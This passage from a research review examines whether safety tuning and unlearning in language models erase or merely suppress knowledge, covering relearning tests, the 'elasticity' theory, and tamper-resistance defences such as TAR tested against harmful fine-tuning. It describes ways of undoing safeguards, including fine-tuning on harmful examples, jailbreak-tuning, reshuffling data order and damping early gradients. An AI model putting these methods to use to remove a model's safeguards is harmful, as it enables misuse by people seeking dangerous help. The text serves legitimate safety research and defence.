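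Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, had already built a test for language models on this principle. They objected that relearning time has no reliable baseline, and that retraining on the forgotten facts may simply teach the model those facts again. So they choose facts that no one could guess from one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and apply unlearning to all of them. They then retrain the model on four fifths of them and test it on the rest. If it gets the remaining facts right, the information must have been in the weights.

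They report a recovery rate, which is the unlearned model's accuracy on the held-out facts after retraining, divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. For knowledge from pretraining, the rate was at least 88% for every method they tried on Llama 3 8B, as long as the model had kept its other abilities. That is far too high for unlearning to have removed everything, although the rate would be well above zero even then, because guessing gets a quarter of four-choice questions right.

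The result was different for invented birthdays that the researchers had taught the model by fine-tuning. Two of the three methods brought the recovery rate for these below 35%. Deeb and Roger suspect that knowledge added by fine-tuning is more superficial and so easier to remove. In a control test, a model that had never learned the birthdays reached at most 31.2% after retraining on four fifths of them, not far above chance.

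The test can miss suppression if a model hides each fact separately, because retraining on some facts would then leave the others hidden. This makes a low score weaker evidence of erasure, though a high score is still strong evidence of suppression.

Researchers still use relearning tests to compare unlearning methods. In *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026) tested a method that also edits the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token in the model. After they retrained Llama 3.1 8B on a few paragraphs about the forgotten subject, it answered 35% of questions correctly, compared with 70% to 76% for earlier methods. Some of those correct answers may come from the paragraphs, but every method got the same retraining, so the scores can still be compared.

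Relearning may also work partly by restoring the wording of answers. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that unlearning mainly suppresses the standard wording of an answer. When the researchers supplied that wording and left out only the forgotten name, the model filled it in about 90% of the time. Retraining on unrelated text with similar sentences could therefore bring back a fact that the text never mentions. Refusal similarly depends on how an answer begins, as Qi and colleagues found when they supplied the start of a harmful answer.

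Tests that look inside the network also need a control. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, Rupa and Andy (2026) trained a simple classifier to tell from a model's activations whether it had memorised a text. Five published unlearning methods stopped a small test model from reciting a sentence but left the classifier's accuracy at 100%. However, part of the signal the classifier picks up in pretrained models doesn't come from memory. Rupa and Andy measured how much better the classifier separates memorised text from ordinary text than it separates two ordinary texts. A pretrained model scored 0.323, and a randomly initialised one, which has memorised nothing, scored 0.188.

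Researchers also disagree about what counts as erasure. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) counts knowledge as erased if no prompt, password or trigger brings it out, even if light fine-tuning might. By that criterion, some of the hidden facts Deeb and Roger found in models would count as erased, and most refusal training would count as concealment, since the right prompt can often get past it.

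### Why refusal is a different case

In all these studies except the refusal experiment, the model regains a capability or knowledge it once had, and the researchers wanted to find out whether it was still there. With safety tuning there is little doubt that it is, because developers usually don't try to remove the knowledge needed to answer harmful requests, and on the wrapper account the old computation continues underneath. When ten examples bring back detailed harmful answers, they confirm that the knowledge survived. Harmful fine-tuning changes the model's tendency to comply, and the speed of that change is much harder to interpret.

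Measuring savings for compliance would require a control model with the same knowledge and skills that had never tended to comply with harmful requests. But any useful assistant complies with nearly everything else it is asked, and extending that habit to harmful requests may take only a few examples, whether or not the model ever complied with them before. In that case, undoing safety tuning with few examples would show that compliance is easy to teach, not that an old tendency had survived beneath the refusals.

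An experiment could separate these explanations with a harmless subject such as chess. One assistant would learn to refuse chess questions from the start of post-training, and another would first learn to answer them and later learn to refuse. If both then needed the same number of training examples to start answering, the second assistant's earlier training would not have sped up relearning, and fast reversal could not be used to infer what the refusal training had left in place. The control would be imperfect, because the base model might have picked up some tendency to answer from its pretraining text.

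Safety tuning may also never turn suppression into erasure, however long it lasts. Luo and colleagues observed slow erasure, but the rules they deleted no longer appeared in the training data, so nothing kept the corresponding representations in use. Safety tuning is normally combined with training on helpful answers, which uses most of the skills that a harmful answer would need. The model also has to understand what it is refusing in order to refuse selectively.

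In the grammar experiment, relearning slowed down because the model had spent longer learning to avoid the deleted rules, even though those rules were still intact inside the network. If refusal behaved the same way, a developer could make it harder to undo just by continuing the safety tuning, without removing any of the knowledge behind the harmful answers.

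## Elasticity: the theory that more alignment is undone faster

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, predict that "the deeper alignment of models, the faster they return to the pre-trained distribution", the opposite of the slowdown that Luo and colleagues observed. On that view, easy reversal could be a sign of heavy safety tuning. The paper won a Best Paper award at a leading language-processing conference in 2025, and later papers often cite it to explain why alignment is fragile.

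They call the general phenomenon elasticity and divide it into resistance and rebound. Resistance is a pretrained model's tendency to keep its original distribution of outputs when developers train it on something new. Rebound is a post-trained model's quick return towards that distribution when someone trains it in the opposite direction. They also define inverse alignment as bringing an aligned model back to within a chosen distance of its base model with far less data than the alignment took. This is a stricter goal than bringing refusal below a threshold, because a model fine-tuned to answer harmful requests usually still writes like an assistant and so may be far from its base model.

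### The compression argument

Ji and colleagues treat a language model as a compressor of its training data. As in the bit counts described earlier, a model that predicts a dataset better also compresses it better. They write each answer in a dataset as a string of zeros and ones and arrange the strings in a tree, with each branch weighted by how often it occurs. A model of limited size learns only the top levels of the tree. If it learns several datasets, each branch's weight is an average across them, with each dataset counted in proportion to its size.

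The compression rate $\gamma^{D_i}$ of a dataset $D_i$ is its encoded length divided by its original length. To compare datasets, Ji and colleagues define a normalized compression rate:

$$\gamma^{D_i/D}=\log M-\gamma^{D_i}$$

Here $D$ is the combined dataset and $M$ is the number of possible answers in the shortened tree. If all $M$ answers were equally likely, each would take $\log M$ bits. Apart from scaling, the normalized rate is therefore how many fewer bits the model needs than blind guessing would.

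The theorem concerns three datasets. $D_1$ is large and stands for pretraining, $D_2$ is much smaller and stands for alignment, and $D_3$ is a still smaller disturbance, such as a little further fine-tuning. With $k=|D_1|/|D_2|$ and $l=|D_3|/|D_2|$, it states that

$$\frac{d\gamma^{D_2/D}}{dl}=\Theta\left(k\,\frac{d\gamma^{D_1/D}}{dl}\right)$$

where $\Theta$ means "equal up to a constant factor". If the pretraining set is 10,000 times larger than the alignment set, a small disturbance changes the model's fit to the alignment data roughly 10,000 times as much.

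Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end. The same force acts on both, so each stretches in inverse proportion to its stiffness. Stiffness corresponds to the size of a dataset, and stretch to the change in how well the model fits that dataset. The alignment dataset is much smaller than the pretraining dataset, so the alignment spring stretches much more.

Suppose a model can only refuse a harmful request or comply with it. Its pretraining data contain 10,000 answers to such requests, 1,000 of them refusals, and its safety data contain 100 answers, all refusals. A model that learns both sets together refuses with probability 1,100/10,100, or 10.89%. Adding ten examples of compliance lowers this to 1,100/10,110, or 10.88%. Each refusal in the safety data now takes 0.0014 bits more to encode, and the average answer in the pretraining data takes 0.000014 bits less. The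 increase is about 100 times the decrease, which matches the ratio of pretraining answers to safety answers.

### Problems with the theorem

In this example the fit to the pretraining data improved slightly, whereas Ji and colleagues state that the fit to both datasets gets worse. That can't happen in their own set-up, because a model that has learned $D_1$ and $D_2$ together already minimizes their total code length. A very small shift in its probabilities therefore leaves the total unchanged, and any bits lost on one dataset are gained on the other. The paper is also inconsistent about the sign. A larger normalized rate means better compression in its formula but worse compression in its text. Correcting the result doesn't change the factor of $k$. For harmful fine-tuning, the corrected result arguably suits the theory better, since the model moves away from its safety data and slightly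 towards its pretraining data.

A more serious problem is that the theorem doesn't account for the order of training. Developers pretrain first and align afterwards, without mixing all the pretraining data back in, which is why a safety-tuned model refuses nearly every harmful request rather than 11% of them. The disturbance the theorem predicts is also far too small, so it leaves out whatever makes refusal collapse in practice. In the invented case, ten examples of compliance changed the refusal rate by a hundredth of a percentage point, but Qi and colleagues undid most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety tuning with ten harmful examples.

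The proof also assumes that answer probabilities follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few answers are very common and most are rare, with the same parameters for every dataset. Ji and colleagues call this their main theoretical limitation. They also assume that the datasets are independent of one another, although pretraining text contains refusals and a base model can already continue a refusal.

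The claim that more alignment is undone faster rests on the experiments, because the theorem doesn't imply it, even taken at face value. In the spring analogy, a larger alignment set is a stiffer spring. In the example, increasing the refusals in the safety data from 100 to 1,000 lowers the ratio from 100 to 10, and the ten compliant examples then add 0.0013 bits to each refusal instead of 0.0014.

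### Experiments on resistance and rebound

To test resistance, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Llama 3 8B on datasets split into three equal parts, saving a copy of the model after each part. Each copy then answered new prompts. The researchers trained earlier copies on later copies' answers, which continues the alignment (forward), and later copies on earlier copies' answers, which reverses it (backward). With Llama 2 7B and the Alpaca data, the training loss between the first two copies was 0.2018 forward and 0.1589 backward. The backward loss was lower in all 27 comparisons, but sometimes by very little. For the same model on a dataset of questions that invite false answers, one comparison gave 0.1721 forward and 0.1719 backward.

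These losses are weak evidence of a pull towards pretraining. The lowest loss a model can reach depends on how predictable the target answers are, and an earlier copy's answers may be more predictable. Counting the steps needed in each direction would better measure how hard reversal is.

The rebound experiments address the question more directly. Ji and colleagues trained Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B on 1,000, 2,000, 5,000 or 10,000 safe answers from BeaverTails, a public dataset of answers labelled safe or unsafe. They then trained each version on between 100 and 2,000 unsafe answers and used another model to score the safety of its output. A parallel experiment used positive and negative film reviews. In both experiments, the models trained on more safe or positive data started with higher scores, but their scores fell faster over the first few opposing examples and then levelled off. Ji and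 colleagues attribute the early drop to rebound, because the model is still far from its pretrained state, and the later plateau to resistance, because the model is by then close to that state.

A faster drop doesn't by itself mean that safety tuning takes fewer examples to undo, since a safer model has further to fall. Suppose two models' refusal rates decay exponentially towards the same floor of 20%, with the gap shrinking by a factor of $e$ for every 100 unsafe examples. A model that starts at 95% initially loses 0.75 percentage points per example, and one that starts at 70% loses 0.5. But the safer model needs about 132 examples to fall to 40%, while the other needs only about 92.

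The final level is therefore better evidence than the slope. Ji and colleagues report that models trained on more positive data scored worse after the negative training than models trained on less. A higher starting score can't explain that. If the curves cross, a model with more alignment training needs less negative training to fall to any score below the crossing point. However, their results are average scores, and these safety scores don't convert directly into refusal rates.

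Rebound also grew with model size and with pretraining. Among Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion weights, the larger ones declined faster at first and more slowly later. Copies of TinyLlama, a small open model, were saved after 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0 trillion tokens of pretraining, and the later copies showed the same pattern. The TinyLlama comparison is cleaner because the model's size stays fixed while the amount of pretraining changes. Bowen and colleagues found a similar size trend for harmful fine-tuning, and in both cases the explanation could instead be that larger models learn more from each example.

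Further runs, most of them using only film reviews, gave similar results. One replaced supervised fine-tuning in the second stage with direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Another used Qwen1.5 72B, by far the largest model in the study. A third reversed the training order, with negative reviews before positive ones.

### Whether more alignment changes the speed

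Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, repeated the two-stage design with Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. They trained the models on safe answers for different numbers of steps, then on unsafe ones. Safety fell rapidly to its starting level every time, and the pattern did not depend on how long the safety training had lasted. These results support a rebound but count against the claim that more alignment makes it faster.

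Misalignment was also easy to undo. When Huang and colleagues trained models on bad advice and then on good advice, a few steps on the good advice removed most of the misaligned behaviour. A short round of fine-tuning may be easy to reverse whatever behaviour it trains.

Their own theory makes the pull depend on how varied the learned answers are. In its simplest form, for a model that chooses among single-token answers, the pull is

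$$F=-S\sum_i p_i^2+(1-S)\sum_j q_j^2$$

where $S$ is the probability of an aligned answer, and $p_i$ and $q_j$ are the probabilities of the particular aligned and misaligned answers within each group. A negative value pulls the model away from alignment. Suppose $S$ is 0.9 and the misaligned answers are so varied that their sum is close to zero. If the model has only one way of refusing, $F$ is −0.9, and if it has ten equally likely ways, $F$ is −0.09.

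Huang and colleagues tested this with four sets of safe answers to the same harmful requests. The first used a single refusal sentence, the second used ten stock refusals, the third used answers written by Qwen3 8B, and the fourth used those answers rewritten in ten styles. Models trained on the less varied sets lost their safety faster when later trained on either harmful data or the harmless Alpaca data. The models compared were at the same level of safety, so a higher starting point doesn't explain the difference. Two models with equally long safety tuning could therefore differ in how easily that tuning is undone because one developer wrote more varied refusals.

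Another result suggests that more alignment is undone more slowly. *LoX* (2025) aligned models on between 22,500 and 65,600 examples, then fine-tuned them on school mathematics problems. Afterwards, attacks succeeded 33% of the time against the model with the least alignment data and 15% against the one with the most. The fine-tuning used harmless data, so the result may not apply to someone deliberately removing refusals. It still conflicts with a general rule that more alignment is less durable.

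### Whether models really return to their pretrained state

Elasticity also predicts where a disturbed model should end up, and some results fit that prediction. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), a version of Llama 3.1 that had refused every harmful request complied with 67.0% of them after training on 100 harmless Alpaca examples, and with 67.9% after 5,000. Ji and colleagues would read the sudden drop in refusals as rebound and the plateau as resistance. But the large gradients on opening tokens that Qi, Panda and colleagues described could produce the same curve, and that explanation doesn't involve the pretraining data.

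In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) measured distance from the base model directly. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 3,000 examples from Dolly, choosing either those with the largest gradients or those with mid-sized gradients. Training on the large-gradient examples left the model closer to its base model (a KL divergence of 0.51, against 0.68 with the mid-sized ones) and further from the aligned model it started as (0.14 against 0.06). Attacks succeeded 15.1% of the time after training on the large-gradient examples and 4.9% after training on the mid-sized ones. Qwen 2.5 7B showed the same pattern.

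This is the most direct support for a literal pull towards pretraining, but Bach and colleagues found only modest evidence for one in the direction of the gradients. In the final layer, larger gradients pointed somewhat more towards the base model's weights (correlations of 0.18 to 0.41), and in the middle layers there was no effect. The examples with the largest gradients were mostly short-answer tasks, on which an aligned model is wordier than the target, so part of the movement may be the loss of a chatty style.

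Other evidence suggests that the return is incomplete. Huang and colleagues took models whose safety had fallen back to its starting level and measured the probability they still assigned to the safe answers from the first stage. In one set of runs with Gemma 2 2B, the average log probability per token was −1.376 before any safety training, −1.152 after 128 steps of safety training and then reversal, and −1.041 after 1,024 steps and reversal. The safe answers remained more probable than before safety training, and the increase was larger after longer training. Some of the increase may come from the models learning Qwen3's writing style, since Qwen3 wrote the safe answers.

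The models with longer earlier safety training also became safe again faster when Huang and colleagues returned to the safe data. This faster relearning is a form of savings for alignment. In these experiments, the amount of safety training correlated with how quickly a model regained its safety, but only a little with how quickly it lost it.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights on different amounts of text about well-behaved and badly behaved AI systems. They gave all the models the same post-training, then fine-tuned them on 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code. Elasticity predicts that the models would return to the rates of misaligned choices they showed after pretraining, but they stayed at their post-training rates.

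The test was fairly gentle. The multiple-choice questions had appeared in earlier training, and Tice and colleagues measured choices between two courses of action, not refusals. There was also limited room for a rebound, since the model with ordinary pretraining data chose the misaligned action 45% of the time before post-training and 34% after it, under somewhat different prompts. Still, Ji and colleagues' theorem covers any small disturbance, and the disturbance in this test was large.

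### What the theory would mean for reversal cost

If Ji and colleagues are right, safety tuning that is easy to undo can be a misleading sign of shallow alignment. Of two models with the same pretraining, the one that loses its refusals after fewer examples could have had more safety tuning. Comparisons between different models would be even harder to interpret, because safety tuning would also be easier to undo in larger models and in those with more pretraining, however the developer had aligned them.

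If reversal takes about as long whatever the length of the safety tuning, as Huang and colleagues found, we can infer almost nothing about how much safety tuning there was from how hard it is to reverse. Easy reversal would be some evidence of light safety tuning only if more alignment made reversal harder, as in *LoX*. Even then, reversal might be easy just because the developer used repetitive refusals.

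It isn't yet clear which of these relationships holds for refusal in current models. Apart from one 72-billion-weight model tested on film reviews, the main rebound experiments used models of 8 billion weights or fewer, with at most a few thousand steps of alignment. Researchers could settle this by giving copies of one large base model different amounts of equally varied safety tuning, then counting how many harmful training examples it takes to push each copy's refusal rate below the same threshold.

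## Tamper resistance: raising the cost on purpose

Developers who publish a model's weights want its safeguards to be hard to remove, whatever that difficulty implies about how deep its alignment goes. Filters and monitors don't help, because anyone running the model can switch them off. Researchers have therefore proposed dozens of defences that change the model itself before release, so that later fine-tuning works badly or not at all. These defences also help us test whether the difficulty of undoing safety tuning measures the depth of alignment. If a defence makes reversal harder, we can look at how it works and check whether the model's alignment changed too.

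### How TAR trains against a simulated attacker

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, describe a defence called Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR). At least three other groups have since attacked it. TAR adapts meta-learning, a kind of training that optimises a model's weights for how the model performs after further training. Meta-learning usually aims for weights that let a model learn new tasks quickly, but TAR aims for weights that make it learn harmful tasks badly.

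The method begins with an ordinary safeguard, which doesn't need to resist tampering. To restrict hazardous knowledge, Tamirisa and colleagues first train the model so that hazardous text produces random-looking internal activations. To protect refusals, they start with a model that already refuses.

Training then runs in two nested loops. In the inner loop, the training program fine-tunes the model on harmful data for 64 steps, as an attacker would. In the outer loop, it measures how unsafe the attacked version has become, using data that the simulated attacker did not train on. It then goes back to the weights from before the attack and changes them slightly, so that the same attack would have done less damage. For hazardous knowledge, the outer loop takes 750 steps. The aim is to make this sum as small as possible:

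$$\lambda_{\text{TR}}\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\big[L_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big]+\lambda_{\text{retain}}\,L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

$\theta$ is the model's weights before the attack, and $\text{attack}(\theta)$ is the weights after it. The tamper-resistance loss $L_{\text{TR}}$ is low if the attacked model is still safe, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages it over a set of simulated attacks. The retain term $L_{\text{retain}}$ preserves the model's abilities, and the two $\lambda$s set how much each term counts.

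Without the retain term, filling the weights with noise would satisfy the training objective well, since no short attack could make such a model dangerous. The term combines the usual next-token loss on harmless text with the squared distance between the model's activations on that text and the activations it produced before tamper-resistance training began.

Computing an exact gradient for the outer loop would require tracing how each starting weight affects all 64 steps of the attack, which takes too much computation for a model with billions of weights. TAR instead treats the attack as a fixed shift in the weights. Suppose the attack moves one weight from 3.0 to 2.2, and the attacked model would be safer if that weight were a little higher. The outer loop then raises the original weight slightly above 3.0, on the assumption that the next attack will shift it by about the same amount.

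The choice of $L_{\text{TR}}$ matters a lot. An earlier method tried to make the attacker's loss as high as possible. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this, the model learned to make the loss spike in the first few steps of an attack, but the loss soon fell again. For hazardous knowledge they therefore maximise entropy, the model's uncertainty about the next token, at many points along the attack. For refusal, $L_{\text{TR}}$ is low if the attacked model still prefers a refusal to a harmful answer.

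### TAR's own tests

Tamirisa and colleagues applied TAR to Llama 3 8B Instruct, then attacked the resulting model by fine-tuning it, by default for 500 steps. They used 26 attacks in biosecurity and 24 each in chemical security and cybersecurity, varying the data, learning rate, batch size and optimiser. The table gives accuracy on multiple-choice questions, where guessing scores 25%. RMU is an earlier unlearning method that was not designed to resist tampering.

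| Subject | Undefended model | RMU, after attacks | TAR, before attacks | TAR, after attacks | General knowledge, undefended → TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 64.9% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 67.3% → 54.7% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 46.0% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 68.2% → 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 42.2% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 68.2% → 60.7% |

On average, the attacks restored nearly all the knowledge that RMU had hidden but little of what TAR had hidden. TAR's resistance came with a loss of about 11 percentage points in general knowledge. Developers can adjust this trade-off through $\lambda_{\text{TR}}$. With $\lambda_{\text{TR}}$ at a quarter of the value used for biosecurity, the model scored 62.5% on general knowledge, and its average score on the hidden knowledge after attacks rose from 35.2% to 39.9%.

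TAR's protection depends on which attacks it simulates during training. One attack that combined hazardous and ordinary text broke early versions of the method. When Tamirisa and colleagues added a 64-step version of it to the simulated attacks, the score after the full 500-step attack fell from 58.7% to 29.7%. Longer simulated attacks also gave longer-lasting protection. A developer can therefore increase resistance by using more computing, but an attacker can choose a method after training is finished. TAR resisted some attacks less reliably, including LoRA attacks, which its training did not include.

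The results for refusal were much weaker. Tamirisa and colleagues fine-tuned several models on 541 conversations in which an assistant complies with harmful requests, then tested them on the harmful requests in HarmBench. TAR's model complied in 63.9% of attempts, a modest improvement on the 72.5% for the same model with ordinary safety tuning. Before any fine-tuning, however, TAR's model was worse, complying in 31.4% of attempts against 14.7% for the ordinary model. TAR had also lowered its conversation score from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10. TAR is therefore mostly evidence about restricting knowledge.

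### Circuit breaking and latent adversarial training

Circuit breaking, also called representation rerouting, trains a model so that harmful requests produce internal activations orthogonal to the ones they used to produce. This is meant to disrupt the computation that leads to a harmful answer, instead of training the model to refuse. In latent adversarial training, a simulated attacker perturbs the model's activations to bring out bad behaviour, and the model learns to behave well despite this.

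Circuit breaking protected a model very well against prompts but badly against fine-tuning. In Tamirisa and colleagues' refusal tests, the model had by far the lowest HarmBench score before fine-tuning, at 1.4%, and the highest afterward, at 84.8%, so the attack worked better against it than against the model with ordinary safety tuning. Resistance to clever prompts is therefore a poor guide to how hard safety tuning is to undo, at least when fine-tuning is allowed.

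### What happened when others repeated the attacks

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) re-examined TAR's biosecurity model and RepNoise, another defence, which pushes harmful representations towards noise. They used the published models and the original code, and at first changed almost nothing except the order of the training examples, shuffling them differently in each of five runs.

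That was enough to break both defences. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two of the three attacks on TAR failed completely and the third recovered an accuracy of about 45%. In the repeats, the best of the five runs exceeded 60% for every attack, close to the model's score before TAR. For RepNoise, the best run at two of the three learning rates produced a model about as harmful as an undefended one.

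Tamirisa and colleagues traced TAR's problem to a software library that ignored their random seeds, so their test attacks had presented the data in orders already used in TAR's training. They corrected the error and now report that protection holds for 500 steps in nearly all attacks, whatever the data order, and varies after that. Qi and colleagues ran their attacks for 1,000 steps, so the two sets of results are compatible. But the first version of the TAR paper had claimed resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps.

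Calculations of reversal cost should also account for the spread between runs. If an attack succeeds in 30% of runs, a researcher who tries it once will probably report that the defence held. But an attacker who tries it five times has an 83% chance of at least one success, since $1-0.7^5\approx0.83$. On average, an attacker needs about three runs to succeed, so the defence has roughly tripled the reversal cost, which is useful but doesn't stop the attack.

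Averages over many attacks can mislead in a similar way. The first version of the TAR paper reported a mean over 28 attacks in biosecurity, 20 of which used the same data with different training settings. Only two used LoRA, which Tamirisa and colleagues had themselves found largely broke the safeguard. Those two results barely affect the mean, but an attacker needs only one method that works. Qi and colleagues point to the certification of safes as a better model for such claims. One rating means that a safe withstands an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes, and it does not cover other tools or longer attempts.

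The first released TAR model scored about 25% on the biosecurity questions in the standard format, but above 45%, without any fine-tuning, when Qi and colleagues put the same questions in the model's usual chat format and read its full answers. Tamirisa and colleagues found hazardous text in their supposedly harmless training data, and a retrained model no longer had this weakness. According to Qi and colleagues, however, the new model had become overly sensitive to harmless biology questions and answered some harmful requests that the original Llama model would have refused.

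### Claimed and tested resistance

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) is the source of the earlier comparison, in which papers claim resistance to thousands of steps and outside testers find several hundred at most. It adds that ordinary safety tuning and unlearning typically fail within dozens of steps.

Some of this gap may come from the units. Casper and colleagues write that the papers count training examples and the outside testers count steps, but Hossain and colleagues, who repeat the comparison, give both figures in steps. One pass through 10,000 examples takes only 156 steps at a batch size of 64, so a paper that reports resistance to 10,000 examples and an outside tester who reports failure at 300 steps could both be right. But the units don't explain the whole gap, because the tests of RepNoise used a batch size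 of 4, at which 10,000 examples would take 2,500 steps, and the first claim for TAR was already in steps.

Rosati and colleagues estimate more directly what TAR adds. In the relearning test described earlier, where a model counts as broken once it scores above 60% on hazardous biology, TAR lasted all 510 steps at the lowest of five learning rates and between 66 and 126 steps on average at the other four. At those four rates, RMU and a model protected by circuit breaking each lasted between 23 and 40 steps. Relearning therefore took about two to three times as long with TAR as with either of the other defenses when the attacker chose a reasonable learning rate.

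Such a difference hardly matters financially. Casper and colleagues point out that even thousands of fine-tuning steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Collecting suitable training data might be a bigger obstacle, but they think it is unclear how much of one. They also found that defences that withstand repeated fine-tuning tend to reduce the model's general knowledge and fluency considerably.

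### TamperBench

The broadest comparison so far is *TamperBench*, in which Hossain and colleagues attacked 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion weights. The models were base and post-trained versions from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. Five were variants of Llama 3 8B Instruct with published defences, including TAR, circuit breaking and latent adversarial training.

The researchers used nine attacks. Two fine-tuned the model on harmless data, to represent a user who weakens the safeguards by accident. Six were deliberate fine-tuning attacks, including three versions of jailbreak-tuning, the technique that Murphy and colleagues had used on commercial models. The ninth perturbed the model's internal representations while it was answering, without changing its weights. For each pair of model and attack, the researchers searched 40 training configurations, or 7,560 trials in all, and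 kept the most harmful result that reduced the model's ability by no more than 10%, as measured by the MMLU-Pro test.

All 21 models failed, with worst-case StrongREJECT scores above 0.74 out of 1. Models of 7 to 8 billion weights without special defences scored between 0.86 and 0.90. One version of jailbreak-tuning was the most effective attack on 14 models, but its average score of 0.84 was only slightly higher than the 0.82 for plain harmful fine-tuning of all the weights. Larger models were no more resistant in smaller trials, where Qwen3-32B reached 0.88 and Llama 3 70B Instruct reached 0.93.

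The limit on lost ability changed which attacks counted. When Hossain and colleagues chose the most harmful configuration regardless of ability, full fine-tuning reduced Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18%. Such a model may comply with every request but still be of little use to someone planning harm.

The published defences barely changed the outcome. CRL, an extension of circuit breaking, had an average score of 0.85 across the deliberate attacks, the same as the undefended Llama model, though it lowered the average for harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26. TAR lowered the worst case by 0.12, the largest improvement, but the defended model scored only about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended one. Hossain and colleagues attribute 8 of the 27 percentage points lost to answers in the wrong format and the rest to wrong answers. StrongREJECT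 scores are higher for specific and convincing answers, so part of TAR's apparent resistance may be due to the model having become worse at answering anything.

Published models might not show a defence at its best, so the researchers also applied seven defences themselves to three models: Llama 3 8B, its post-trained version and Qwen3-8B. On the two post-trained models, four of the defences changed the average harm from deliberate attacks by no more than 0.04. Two others cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to below 0.1 but still left average harm at 0.70 or more. The seventh, TAR, reduced average harm from 0.85 to 0.79 on the post-trained Llama and had no effect on the other models.

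Some defences did better against a weak attack, limited to 64 steps with only 2% harmful data. On Qwen3-8B, a defence called Booster cut the score after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07 once Hossain and colleagues had tuned its settings. Against the full-strength attack, no tuned defence got the score below 0.82. Booster would therefore be useful against accidents, or against a customer of a fine-tuning service who can slip in only a few harmful examples. It would not stop someone who has the weights and is trying to remove the safeguards.

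*TamperBench* gives the attacker a generous budget and measures the resulting harm, so it doesn't measure reversal cost directly. A defence that raised the number of steps needed to undo safety tuning from 10 to 200 could look useless if the search included 200-step runs. The results rule out strong protection, but not a moderate increase in cost like the one Rosati and colleagues measured for TAR.

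Perturbing internal representations had comparatively mild effects on models with 7 to 8 billion weights. Even so, *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that people who run a model themselves may not need to change its weights, because they can manipulate prompts or internal representations at much lower cost. Measuring only resistance to fine-tuning may therefore overstate the cost of undoing safety tuning.

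### Base and post-trained models under the same attack

Hossain and colleagues also compared base models with their post-trained versions after the same attacks. If safety tuning left any lasting resistance, the post-trained version should end up less harmful. This was generally true in the Qwen3 family. Across deliberate attacks, Qwen3-4B had an average harmfulness score of 0.76, compared with 0.84 for its base model, and their worst-case scores were 0.85 and 0.89 respectively. In the Llama 3 family, the post-trained versions were usually more harmful than the base models, clearly at 1 billion weights but only slightly at 3 and 8 billion.

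The components of the score partly explain this. After the attacks, the post-trained Qwen models refused more often than their base models and also gave poorer answers. The post-trained Llama models refused about as often as their base models but gave better answers, probably because they had learned to follow instructions. Some effects of post-training therefore survived harmful fine-tuning in both families, but in Llama the surviving effect was skill at answering rather than caution.

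This makes it hard to read the scores as a measure of how deep safety tuning went. Comparing refusal rates alone would be more informative, and on that measure Qwen3 shows some lasting resistance and Llama 3 shows none. The companies' post-training differed in many ways besides safety, and Qwen's training details are unknown, so two model families aren't enough to say what caused the difference.

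### A changed model or an obstructed optimiser

A defence can make reversal slower by moving the model further from harmful behaviour or by making each training step less effective. Rosati and colleagues use a standard result from optimisation theory that shows why a count of steps can't separate the two. For a smooth, bowl-shaped loss, the best method that uses only gradients is guaranteed to get within $\epsilon$ of the minimum after about

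$$k=\sqrt{\frac{2L\,\lVert\theta_0-\theta_*\rVert^2}{\epsilon}}-1$$

steps. Here $\theta_0$ is the starting weights, $\theta_*$ is the weights at the minimum, and $L$ is a limit on how sharply the loss curves. Doubling the distance between $\theta_0$ and $\theta_*$ roughly doubles the number of steps, but so does making the curvature four times as large. The loss of a real language model isn't bowl-shaped, so the formula is only a guide.

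Distance is the only one of the two quantities that has much to do with depth. But it measures how far the safety-tuned model is from a harmful one, which may differ from how far safety tuning moved the model. Rosati and colleagues doubt that developers can gain much from increasing this distance, because pretrained models already lie close to good solutions for most tasks and methods designed to increase the distance have proved ineffective. Their defence, SpecDef, works entirely through curvature, much like the protected filter imagined earlier.

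The evidence on TAR suggests that it mainly obstructs fine-tuning attacks. Qi and colleagues plotted the loss during two attacks that often failed and found a large spike in the first few steps, where the gradients were enormous. They suspect that these gradients changed the weights so drastically that the model broke. When they kept the early steps small, the spike largely disappeared, the loss fell smoothly and the attack recovered most of the hazardous knowledge every time. A safeguard that depends on training being unstable at the start is a barrier to one way of changing the model, and is hard to see as a deeper form of alignment.

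TAR's own tests are consistent with this. In one attack, for about the first 200 steps, the model's predictions on hazardous text treated nearly every token in its vocabulary as equally likely (close to maximum entropy). Tamirisa and colleagues also report that when an attacked model still scored low on hazardous questions, it scored low on general knowledge too. This counts as a success for the defence under the definition of reversal cost used here, which requires the attacker to preserve the model's abilities. But the model scored low because the attack had damaged it, not because it had kept its values or its caution.

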